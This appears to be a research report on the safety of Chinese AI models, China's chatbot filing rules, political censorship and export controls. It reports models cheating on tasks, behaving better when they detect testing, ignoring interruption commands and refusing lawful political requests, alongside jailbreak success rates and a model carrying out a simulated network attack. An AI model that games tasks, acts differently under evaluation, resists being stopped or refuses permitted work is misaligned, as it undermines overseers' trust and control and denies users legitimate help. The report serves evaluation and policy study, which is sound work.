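K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from this that K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once someone had given it a way in and told it to attack. The simulation had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run company would be a harder target.

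K3 was willing to help build exploits but mostly failed, which limits the damage it can do. The same willingness would matter more in a more capable model, and Moonshot's own figures suggest that K3.1 Pro is much more capable than K3. In early December, the list of CAISI news published by NIST, which houses CAISI, included no assessment of K3.1 Pro or of any Qwen flagship.

#### DeepSeek V4

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro in April 2026 but reported only its capabilities and costs. It found the model about eight months behind the American frontier. To make estimates of this kind, CAISI gives every model an ability, θ, and every task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the probability of success is

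1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI uses the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty, then compares the ability of the model it is evaluating with the trend among American models. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and 400 extra points of ability mean ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93% of the time if DeepSeek's model solves it half the time. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and programming as well as hacking, so the score is a poor guide to any single danger.

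For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, UK AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 on 70 hacking tasks, ranging in difficulty from technically minded beginner to expert. Safeguards hardly got in the way. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused, mostly when a task involved taking a program apart to see how it worked, but it complied after the testers repeated the request a few times.

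The refusal results don't rank the two companies consistently. UK AISI reported occasional refusals by DeepSeek's model and none by Z.ai's, but in CAISI's biology test, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the stricter of the two. Z.ai may have put more work into biology, DeepSeek may have been more cautious about one type of hacking task, or DeepSeek's refusals may have been largely accidental.

#### GLM-5.3

At least four organisations outside China have examined GLM-5.3. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI found that it was the most cyber-capable open-weight model, a finding that *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) noted later that month. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which ran its own tests and got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time using simple techniques. The same attacks failed against Claude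 models with their safeguards on.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai for customers, which is a reason to want someone else to repeat the test. But the result is not surprising given CAISI's work on GLM-5.2, whose refusals fell sharply when requests didn't mention a crime. It is harder to reconcile with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was moderately resistant to public jailbreaks. Z.ai may have weakened the refusals in the new version, or Anthropic's techniques may have worked better than the public jailbreaks CAISI used.

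Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, looked at longer attacks. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Counting a scenario as completed after one success, even among several failures, is generous but sensible here, because an attacker can also try several times.

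In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored its instructions, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes some of this as cheating. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not prevent this, because the user's request here is harmless. The behavior resembles the reward hacking that DeepSeek's engineers saw during training.

In an evaluation published on 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai's own figures show a similar jump, so the company seems to have reported this ability honestly.

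So much attention to one company biases the findings. UK AISI said it chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release. Foreign governments have good reason to test such models first, but this means Z.ai accumulates bad findings partly because its models are strong and easy to obtain. Tencent and Baidu have had much less foreign testing, which is not evidence that their models are safer. Government tests of Chinese models also do not always cover misuse. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025 covered the model's abilities and its political censorship, but not its response to requests for help with an attack.

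### Chinese testers

CAICT, the state research institute that announced the December 2024 pledge, found similar weaknesses a year before CAISI did. It assessed 15 open-source coding models in July 2025 and rated the risk "controllable" for one, low for three, medium for nine and high for two.

According to AI Safety in China's summary of the results, testers without expertise who asked for attack code in plain language got working code in 32.7% of attempts. In 9.5% of cases, the code could do real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced prompt attacks. When testers gave them existing code to rewrite for a malicious purpose, the models resisted 53.7% of the time. A Chinese ministry's own think tank tested for these problems and found them, which weakens the argument that AI-assisted hacking is a Western preoccupation.

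The results show much less about which company did worst, because CAICT anonymised most of them. According to ChinAI, two of the models came from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Z.ai. Eleven models were rated a medium or high risk, and DeepSeek and Z.ai had only six models between them, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been in that group. This is weak evidence against Alibaba, since a company with most of the models would be expected to have many of those ratings.

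CAICT does sometimes name a model. In a joint test with Ant Group, the financial technology company, it found that 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories. This content-safety finding is unusual because it concerns the text a reasoning model writes before its answer, which can contain forbidden material even if the model then refuses.

Anonymous results may still help the companies if CAICT privately tells each one how its models did. But customers can't use the results to choose a safer product, and a company with bad scores risks no embarrassment.

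In February 2026 CAICT published a second version of its AI safety benchmark, which added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Its published results in 2025 had covered only coding models and hallucinations. The first results of 2026 were for agents that run on devices such as phones. These agents rarely produced harmful text, but many did not reliably refuse harmful actions. The categories CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark, and AI Safety in China wrote that it was unclear when CAICT would test the rest.

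Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, publishes results by company. Its monitoring platform tracks models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers and combines each model's capabilities and the safety of its responses into a risk index. The first report covered the third quarter of 2025. Over the preceding year, the index for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose sharply and then fell in hacking, biology and chemistry, while the index for Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply in biology.

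Concordia also tried 31 kinds of jailbreak on the models. Only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 out of 100 for resistance. Open-weight and closed models were about equally safe overall, except in biology, where the open-weight ones did noticeably worse. The report predates every model in CAISI's July 2026 comparison, so it is better evidence of how the safety of the companies' models was changing than of how safe they are now.

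### How the choice of test changes the ranking

Two Chinese research groups have tested many of the same companies' models and reached very different rankings. *DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo et al., 2026) tested 14 models from China and abroad. It comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published a framework of yellow and red lines. Its frontier-risk tests included deception, manipulation, deliberate underperformance and dangerous knowledge, and scored each model by how often it behaved safely.

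Kimi K2 Thinking came first, with 74.93%, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. DeepSeek's R1 was ninth. The bottom three were Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-flash and Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air, which came last with 62.09%.

Kimi's first place depends on the test of dangerous knowledge, on which it scored 93.23% and no other model reached 81%. Without that test, Kimi would fall to fourth. The overall score is a plain average of nine tests, and Kimi's results ranged from 98.08% on one of them to 1.11% on manipulation, where it tied for last. A model can do well on the dangerous-knowledge test either by refusing to answer or by not knowing the answers. Lack of knowledge seems an unlikely explanation for Kimi's score, because Kimi K2 Thinking got 83.8% of graduate-level science questions right when CAISI tested it.

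GLM-4.5-Air's last place is no stronger as evidence about Z.ai. The bottom three were all small or lightweight models, which companies build to be cheap and fast, while Moonshot's entry was a flagship. Zhang and colleagues found that smaller and faster models did worse on tests of honesty. The ranking may therefore reflect which model they picked from each company more than differences between the companies.

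The order changes again for content safety, which Zhang and colleagues tested separately. Qwen3 was in the top tier with Claude, although it had come twelfth for frontier risk. Moonshot's Kimi, which had come first for frontier risk, was in the lowest of the four tiers, and DeepSeek was in the third. This pattern would be expected if companies train for the two kinds of safety separately, and it is a good reason not to treat a high score on either as a sign of general care.

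In the content tests, closed models averaged 72.62% on text and open models 71.62%. The testers' software reaches closed models through their developers' services and runs open models directly, much as CAISI did. The gap was only one percentage point, so company filters may add little protection against ordinary harmful text, even if they matter a great deal for biology or hacking. All such scores may overstate how safe the models are in normal use, because some models behave better when they detect that they are being tested. GLM-4.5-Air had the worst score of the 14 models for this tendency.

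#### Jailbreaks in ForesightSafety Bench

In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion about Z.ai. Their group includes Yi Zeng, the Beijing researcher who helped grade companies for the AI Safety Index. They asked models for six kinds of harmful content, including privacy violations, hate, sexual material and help with crime, and then repeated the requests with five jailbreak methods. In a separate test, they told agents to stop mid-task and counted how often the agents failed to respond properly.

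| Model | Harmful answers, asked directly | Harmful answers, with jailbreaks | Failures to respond to an interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 11.67% | 45.33% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.33% | 9.60% | 33% |
| Kimi K2 | 1.33% | 18.00% | 21% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.33% | 0.73% | 0.09% (probably 9%) |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.33% | 11.07% | 0.11% (probably 11%) |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 2.00% | 4.60% | 17% |
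| GLM-4.7 | 3.00% | 2.40% | 5% |

Two entries in the last column, 0.09 and 0.11, are probably fractions entered by mistake, since every other figure that Tong and colleagues give for interruptions is a whole percentage. If so, GLM-4.7 was the best Chinese model on that test; otherwise, Kimi K2.5 was.

Most of the models score almost the same on direct requests. The scores for each kind of harm are multiples of two percentage points, which suggests that the test had 50 questions of each kind, or 300 in total. If so, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max each gave one harmful answer, and GLM-4.7 gave nine. With jailbreaks, the models differ by more than chance can explain. Out of what would have been 1,500 attempts, Kimi K2.5 would have failed in 11, GLM-4.7 in 36, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 144 and Speciale in 680.

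Kimi K2.5's advantage over GLM-4.7 in the averages came mostly from categories such as privacy and hate. On requests for help with crime, which include hacking and weapons and matter most for frontier risk, both models scored 0.40% under jailbreaks.

Tong and colleagues also tested dangerous science requests. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 gave harmful answers to 24.7% of direct chemistry requests, compared with 8.9% for the older Kimi K2. In biology the figures were 28.2% and 19.3%. The newer model did worse on these requests even though it was far harder to jailbreak on general subjects.

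ByteDance's models are another example of how much the version matters. Doubao-Seed-1.6 gave harmful answers to only 3.93% of jailbreak attempts in this benchmark. In DeepSight's test, the faster version, Doubao-Seed-1.6-flash, accepted every harmless request but refused only 36% of harmful ones. The two tests used different questions as well as different models, but a customer could easily take both models for "Doubao 1.6".

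The largest gap in the table is between DeepSeek's V3.2 and Speciale, a version of V3.2 optimised for long reasoning. Jailbreaks worked on Speciale nearly five times as often. Tong and colleagues see this as a trade-off between reasoning ability and safety. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek did less safety training on a specialised model. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations, but K2.5 shows that a more capable model isn't necessarily easier to jailbreak than its predecessor.

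Because models from the same company differ in these ways, the company's characteristics can explain only part of the results. Moonshot had the same founder, the same national rules and the same practice of releasing weights when it made K2 and K2.5, but the jailbreak success rate fell from 18% to under 1%. DeepSeek's ownership was also the same for Speciale as for the ordinary V3.2. Regulation or ownership may influence how much a company cares about a certain risk, but a model's score also depends on decisions its engineers make for each release.

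## Content rules and the filing a public chatbot must pass

National regulation is the one outside influence on those engineers that all eight companies share. Its core is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which seven agencies led by the CAC issued in July and which took effect on 15 August. The Measures bind anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, whether through an app or an API. They exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. A company could therefore train a model, test it privately and sell it only to foreigners without coming under the Measures.

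Providers must get their training data lawfully, respect intellectual property and normally obtain consent before using personal information. Their services must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and must not produce prohibited content, which ranges from incitement to overthrow the socialist system to obscenity and harmful falsehoods. The Measures treat the provider as the producer of whatever its chatbot generates, so the company is responsible for a bad answer even if a user worked hard to get it. When a provider finds illegal content, it must stop it, correct the model through further training and report it to regulators.

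Providers must also sign a service agreement with users, protect what users type, keep minors from becoming dependent on the service, and run a complaints channel with published time limits. They must warn or suspend users who break the law and report them to the authorities.

The Measures set no fines of their own. For penalties, they refer to existing laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal information. If those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Suspension is probably the most serious threat to a consumer app, because its users can switch to a rival the same day.

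The CAC's earlier draft, from April 2023, was much stricter. According to the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, it would have required companies to ensure that all their training data and outputs were true and accurate, which was effectively impossible. Chinese scholars objected in public and Baidu lobbied quietly. The final text requires only that companies take effective measures to improve accuracy.

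### From training data to approval

The Measures require a safety assessment and a filing for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, these include all typical public chatbots and image generators, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Its pseudonymous author, Bit Wise, interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024.

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, first published the detailed instructions in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the current version, national standard GB/T 45654-2025, as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The main thresholds are the same in both. Some companies that must meet these requirements also helped write them. Z.ai worked on the 2024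 document, DeepSeek on the 2025 standard, and Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax on both.

A company starts by screening its training data. Before collecting from a source such as a website, it checks a random sample and rejects the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It checks again after collection and then filters everything. Finally, people inspect a sample of each type of data, such as text or images, and software inspects a larger sample.

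The company next compiles a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates every week. The list must cover 17 of the standard's 31 risks, namely the eight violations of socialist values and the nine forms of discrimination. The other 14 risks include commercial offences, violations of individual rights and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

The company also compiles a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and updates it monthly. It picks at least 1,000 at random, asks the model these questions and counts the acceptable answers.

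Two more banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, as well as gender and health. Without the second bank, a company could pass by building a chatbot that refused to discuss China at all.

| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed |
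|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type | 96% clean | 160 |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% clean | 2 in 100 |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 15 answered |
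| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 15 refused |

Suppose a model gives 93 bad answers to 1,000 questions. It passes with a score of 90.7%, and would still pass with seven more bad answers. It then answers 12 of the 300 questions it should refuse (4%) and refuses 14 of the 300 it should answer (4.7%). It passes both of these tests, but would fail with 16 mistakes (5.3%) in either.

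The 90% mark applies to all the risks together, so a model can do very badly on one risk and still pass. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 about promoting terrorism, and a random draw of 1,000 would include about 25 of those. A model that got all 25 wrong could give 75 other bad answers and still pass. The refusal tests might catch it, but they also have no separate pass mark for each risk.

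The standard defines "model-generated content" as the model's own output before any other processing. Read literally, this means a company must train the model itself to pass the output test and can't rely on a filter. This matters for open-weight models because the effects of that training remain if the company later publishes the same weights.

The company then takes its results to the regulators. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes two required filings, an algorithm filing with the central CAC and a generative AI filing with its provincial office. The lawyers who spoke to Bit Wise considered the algorithm filing largely a formality and the generative AI filing much harder. For the generative AI filing, a company submits its self-assessment, user agreement, annotation rules, keyword list and test questions, and gives officials test accounts to try the model before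 launch. If the officials dislike the model's behaviour, the company retrains it and they test it again, sometimes for several rounds. The officials' questions are secret, though everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected political and other content to be the main concern.

Scholars disagree about whether this is a registration or a licence. Licence seems the better word, since officials can keep a public chatbot offline until they are satisfied. Many companies do get one. The CAC had approved 190 models by August 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* puts the total at 796 services by the end of February 2026. The government publishes only the approvals, so outsiders don't know how many applications have stalled.

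After approval, the company must still reassess a model after an important update, monitor what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter prohibited material. The standard's American translators doubted that regulators could enforce its stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release new models.

### Labels, companions and children

Labelling rules in force since September 2025 require visible notices on AI-generated content and hidden marks in the files. The filing standard's output assessment also covers image and video labelling. Live products must show their model name and filing or registration number.

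Enforcement seems to fall mostly on the people who post the content. Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance vendor, counts 13,421 accounts penalised and more than 543,000 items removed in a labelling campaign in February 2026. It also lists five cases of unfair competition involving AI that month, with fines of 5,000 to 360,000 yuan, which would be trivial for Alibaba or ByteDance.

The CAC and four other agencies issued rules on companion chatbots on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. In *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the newsletter AI Safety in China compared the final text with the December draft. The rules now apply only to services that offer "continuous emotional interaction", so tutoring bots and office assistants are exempt. The draft would have required a human to take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user expressed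 suicidal thoughts. The final rules require "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact, which is much cheaper for a service with millions of users.

Protection for children became stricter. Companies may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member. They need parental consent for users under 14 and must provide separate modes for different age groups. They may not generate content for minors that could lead them to copy unsafe behaviour or develop extreme emotions.

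Of the eight companies, MiniMax is probably among the most affected, because its consumer apps include Xingye, where users talk to invented characters. The same rule applies to Z.ai, but only MiniMax has to redesign a product, because Z.ai's coding subscription is very different from a virtual companion.

### Why the burden differs between companies

Much of the filing takes a small company about as much work as a large one. Moonshot and ByteDance, for example, both need 10,000 keywords and 2,000 test questions. Other work grows with the service, because the number of monitoring staff has to match its scale and more users bring more complaints and suspensions. A company also has to check each type of training data separately, so a model trained on text, images, audio and video needs at least 16,000 manual checks, compared with 4,000 for a text-only model.

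ByteDance's Doubao is a mass consumer app that handles several of these media, so ByteDance bears the full compliance burden. A company can shift part of that burden to others by selling access to its model or publishing the weights.

| What the company does | Who carries the burden in China |
|---|---|
| Runs a public chatbot | The company files the model and deals with all its users |
| Sells a filed model to app makers through an API | The company files the model; each app maker registers its app and deals with the app's users |
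| Publishes weights that others modify and offer as a service | Whoever offers the service probably has to file |
| Serves only users abroad | Nobody, under the Measures |

Local offices handle the registration in the second row, which is lighter than a filing. AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* reports that 598 applications had registered by the end of June 2026. Its *What is China's AIGC Filing?* says that an app maker that changes the model's weights is much more likely to need a full filing. AppInChina sells help with these procedures, so it has some interest in making them sound demanding.

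The Measures explicitly cover developers that sell access to their models through APIs. In its 2024 document, TC260 also told companies building on someone else's model to use one that had been filed. A developer that wants Chinese app makers as customers therefore has a commercial reason to file. The app maker is still responsible for its own interface, content controls and complaints. Bit Wise found that public products faced much higher hurdles than business ones, and suggested this might push companies to focus on business customers or launch abroad first.

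These differences are a matter of degree. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their weights but also run consumer apps in China, so they need the same approval as Doubao. They can have fewer monitors because they have fewer users, and revenue from abroad adds no filing work in China. ByteDance already had moderators and content filters for its video and news apps, so Doubao may cost it less per user than a new app would cost a start-up. None of the companies publishes figures that would settle this.

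### What the models refuse to say about politics

The effect of the rules should be clearest on political questions. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 such questions to Chinese and foreign models. The Chinese models refused far more often, gave shorter answers and made more factual errors. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* puts the refusal rates at 30 to 60% for the Chinese models and 0 to 3% for the Western ones. The gap shrank on less sensitive questions, so general caution or weaker technology can't fully explain it.

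In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6 and American models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the names of the cities and the government.

| Share of requests refused | Set in China | Set abroad | Invented place |
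|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi gave detailed advice on a petition in a Canadian city, but when the city was Chinese, Kimi declined and pointed the user to official channels.

The Chinese models refused 53.7% of requests to mobilise people in support of a government, compared with 41.7% of requests that merely expressed opposition to one. This fits the Measures, which single out services capable of social mobilisation. It also fits older research on Chinese social media, which found that censors often tolerated complaints but removed posts that could bring people together.

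This pattern doesn't prove that regulation is the cause. Liu and colleagues note that they observed the models' behaviour, not the decisions behind it. American models, which have no filing to pass, also refused more when the request concerned China, so training data could explain part of the pattern. But the gap was much larger in the Chinese models, and companies that must submit a list of banned keywords to the government probably train their models with that government in mind.

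The limit on refusals evidently doesn't prevent this. A company writes its own questions for that test, and the required subjects include geography, customs and history. A model can discuss all of these and still refuse to help with a petition in Shanghai. A company also has more to fear from one scandalous answer than from many unnecessary refusals, which may be why the models refuse so much ordinary criticism as well as requests for help with organising.

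Liu and colleagues asked the four Chinese models only to classify the requests by how far they involved collective action, not to help with them. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi never refused. ByteDance's Doubao refused 62 of 432 times, always on requests about political organising in China. This is a single experiment, but the difference fits the argument about mass consumer apps, since ByteDance has the most to lose at home if its chatbot offends the authorities.

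#### How hard the output test is

Foreign models would often pass the output test too. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 2,303 questions in Chinese and judged the answers against TC260's requirements. Alibaba's Qwen3 complied 98.0% of the time, Moonshot's Kimi-K2 96.8% and Z.ai's GLM-4.7 91.6%. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 scored 98.3%, and five of the 11 foreign models met the threshold.

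At GLM-4.7's rate, a model would give about 84 bad answers to a draw of 1,000 questions, which is close to the limit of 100 but would usually pass. The foreign models did well partly because much of the test covers things that developers everywhere train against, such as discrimination and violence. A company can therefore get most of the way to 90% with ordinary safety training. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was widest on questions about the constitution and socialist values. A Chinese filing is distinctive because it includes these political questions and because officials try the model themselves.

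#### The app and the download

Some of the political control is in the companies' filters. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested how well models read annual reports. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions sent through Moonshot's own API but answered the same 20 when they were sent through an intermediary. Eight of the refusals concerned the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Six concerned Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive, so the filter seems to have blocked those questions by mistake.

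Three DeepSeek models refused the same five Moutai questions with the error message "Content Exists Risk". Z.ai's GLM-5 refused questions about the clothing company Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions protests in Hong Kong. Such refusals were very rare, but they show that the paid APIs businesses use have filters, as do the consumer apps.

*R1dacted* (2025) found a similar split in Alibaba's QwQ-32B, with little censorship in the downloaded model and much more on the official website. A lightly censored Chinese model could probably still reach the standard's 90% mark, even though the standard tests the model without filters, if five foreign models can.

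The evidence on DeepSeek's R1 is less consistent. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. R1's answers differed clearly from those of a group of mostly Western models, but the answers of a copy hosted by Amazon did not. This suggests that the difference came from DeepSeek's own service. Yet Colville got set phrases about Uyghur culture from a later version, R1-0528, through an outside provider, which suggests that the phrases came from training. DeepSeek may have trained the later version more strictly. Or the provider may have passed his question on to DeepSeek's own servers, since the finance test shows how much a request's route can matter.

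DeepSeek's own service was filtering R1 in early 2025. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which researchers used DeepSeek's API to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 sensitive topics. The API sometimes returned the "Content Exists Risk" error instead of an answer.

A model's answers can also depend on the language of the question. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-Z1 answered all 32 sensitive questions accurately and in detail in English, but refused those about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong in Chinese. The Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese and 2% in English, often by recommending official channels.

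Counting refusals therefore misses part of the control over what models say, and it may miss more over time. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested models that interpret images. Alibaba's older Qwen2-VL-7B refused 9.0% of prompts about politically sensitive pictures. Z.ai's newer GLM-4.6V-Flash refused 0.1%, less than any of the foreign models, but a model that always answers can still give the government's version of events.

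### Testing habits or censorship

Do these rules make companies better at handling frontier risk, or do they use up the effort that frontier risk needs?

The optimistic view is that the tools companies build for the filing could also help against frontier risks. To file a chatbot, a company has to write test questions, train the model to refuse some requests, build classifiers, monitor users and test again after major updates. A company worried about biological weapons would need to do all of this too. DeepSeek's keyword-based review system for R1 appears to have been built for the filing, and it could screen for pathogens as easily as for politics. The standard also requires checks for hidden backdoors in the model and monitoring for attempts to manipulate it. Officials already have access to models before launch, and Bit Wise suggested that such a system could become a powerful tool against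 frontier risks if officials wanted to use it that way.

So far they have shown little sign of wanting to. TC260's 2024 document did tell companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to the use of AI for malware and biological or chemical weapons, but it included no test for these risks. The 2025 standard dropped the passage, and none of the 31 risks it lists is help with building a weapon. A company can therefore write all 2,000 questions without including one about pathogens. TC260 deals with such dangers in a separate governance framework, which is not part of the filing.

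CAICT's voluntary tests also narrowed for a while. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that the institute's first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included "appeal for power" and hostility to humanity. Such topics were missing from the 2025 results, but the 2026 version of the benchmark includes similar topics again.

Even if the equipment used for censorship carries over to guarding against weapons, the skill may not. A censor has to recognise a topic, while someone guarding against weapons has to judge how much harm an answer could do. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* found that Chinese models refused even a plain factual question about Tiananmen, whereas Microsoft's Phi-4 refused more often as the wording became more provocative. A model trained like the Chinese ones might refuse every question that mentions anthrax, including a farmer's,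 and answer a dangerous request that avoids the word.

Censorship can make a model look safer than it is. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will help spread propaganda, and two Chinese labs' models complied less than most Western ones. A further test using 50 well-founded claims critical of China showed that part of the two labs' apparent caution was political filtering, which does nothing to stop propaganda on other subjects.

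The claim that censorship drains resources from other safety work is harder to support, because no company publishes how its safety staff spend their time. A company relieved of its censorship work might also spend the money on training a better model. The claim is plausible for a start-up with a handful of safety staff, who would have less time to write biology tests if they also had to write keyword lists.

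The rules seem to have given every company safety tools without requiring any of them to use those tools on frontier risk. DeepSight's results fit this, since Qwen3 and Kimi K2 Thinking roughly swapped ranks between its content tests and its frontier-risk tests. If the work done for the filing reliably helped with frontier risk, the two rankings should be more alike.

ByteDance offers another rough check because it has perhaps the heaviest filing burden. Its models should be among the best guarded if filing work built useful habits, and among the worst if that work drained effort. In the jailbreak tests by Tong and colleagues, its Doubao-Seed-1.8 did worse than Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 but better than DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max.

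## State policy on dangerous capabilities and on exporting models

The filing barely covers frontier risk, but Chinese officials have written about it elsewhere since 2024, mostly as advice. The main exception is an October 2026 proposal by two ministries to add 23 AI technologies to the list of exports that China bans or licenses.

### Frameworks, warnings and draft laws

TC260, the committee behind the filing standard, also publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework. Version 1.0, released in September 2024, combined broad principles with a classification of risks. TC260 wrote it to implement China's diplomatic initiative on AI governance, according to DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024).

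Version 2.0 followed a year later. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that it showed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. TC260 also introduced five levels of risk, from low to "extremely serious". The level depends on where the AI is used, how widely it is used and how intelligent it is, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Version 3.0 came out in September 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping met Donald Trump, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026).

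Version 2.0 of the framework advises developers to grade the risks of their systems and test for them regularly, but it is not legally binding.

TC260's advice can become a requirement, as its 2024 instructions for the filing did when they were made a national standard. SESEC expects the five risk levels to lead to new standards too. But so far TC260 has cut frontier-risk content from the filing standard, dropping the passage on malware and weapons in 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that this division of labour suits the CAC, which has avoided rushing out new binding rules and keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates.

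Concordia AI reported that in September 2026 the CAC itself warned about loss of control and the misuse of AI in biology. The warning doesn't oblige companies to do anything, but it could matter more than the framework because CAC officials could add pathogens to their secret pre-launch questions without changing any rule. A company with a pending filing would be unwise to ignore the dangers the CAC had just named.

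The draft AI laws in circulation have the least force of all, because they require nothing of developers unless lawmakers adopt their ideas. The best known, the Model Law on Artificial Intelligence, comes from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, note that neither the legislature nor the government asked for it, and that its full title describes it as an expert draft.

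The scholar Huang Li wants the government to list models whose weights companies may not publish. The list would include any model that could help someone work out how to make a chemical or biological weapon, or whose weights, if published, could help people find security holes. Taken literally, the second criterion would have stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3.

The newsletter techieray notes that China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, is binding and mentions AI governance. However, China still has no national requirement to test for frontier risks.

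### The draft export catalogue

The commerce and science ministries keep a catalogue of technologies that companies may not freely export. The version in force, MOFCOM and MOST's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), bans the export of prohibited technologies and requires a licence to export restricted ones.

On 16 October 2026 the ministries published a draft that would extend export controls to 40 more technologies, prohibiting exports of 14 and restricting exports of 26. Of the 40, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine (Yicai Global, *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*, 2026). The draft would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and for rewriting it so that security software no longer recognises it. AI-assisted vulnerability discovery would only be restricted, presumably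 because defenders need it too.

This line between attack and defence is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. GLM-5.3 can find a flaw and write the program that exploits it, and Z.ai sells the flaw-finding as a service. If officials treated every model that can write an exploit as malicious-code technology, they would have to ban the export of most strong coding models, which they plainly do not intend. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations on the draft are waiting for clearer operating instructions, according to *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV.

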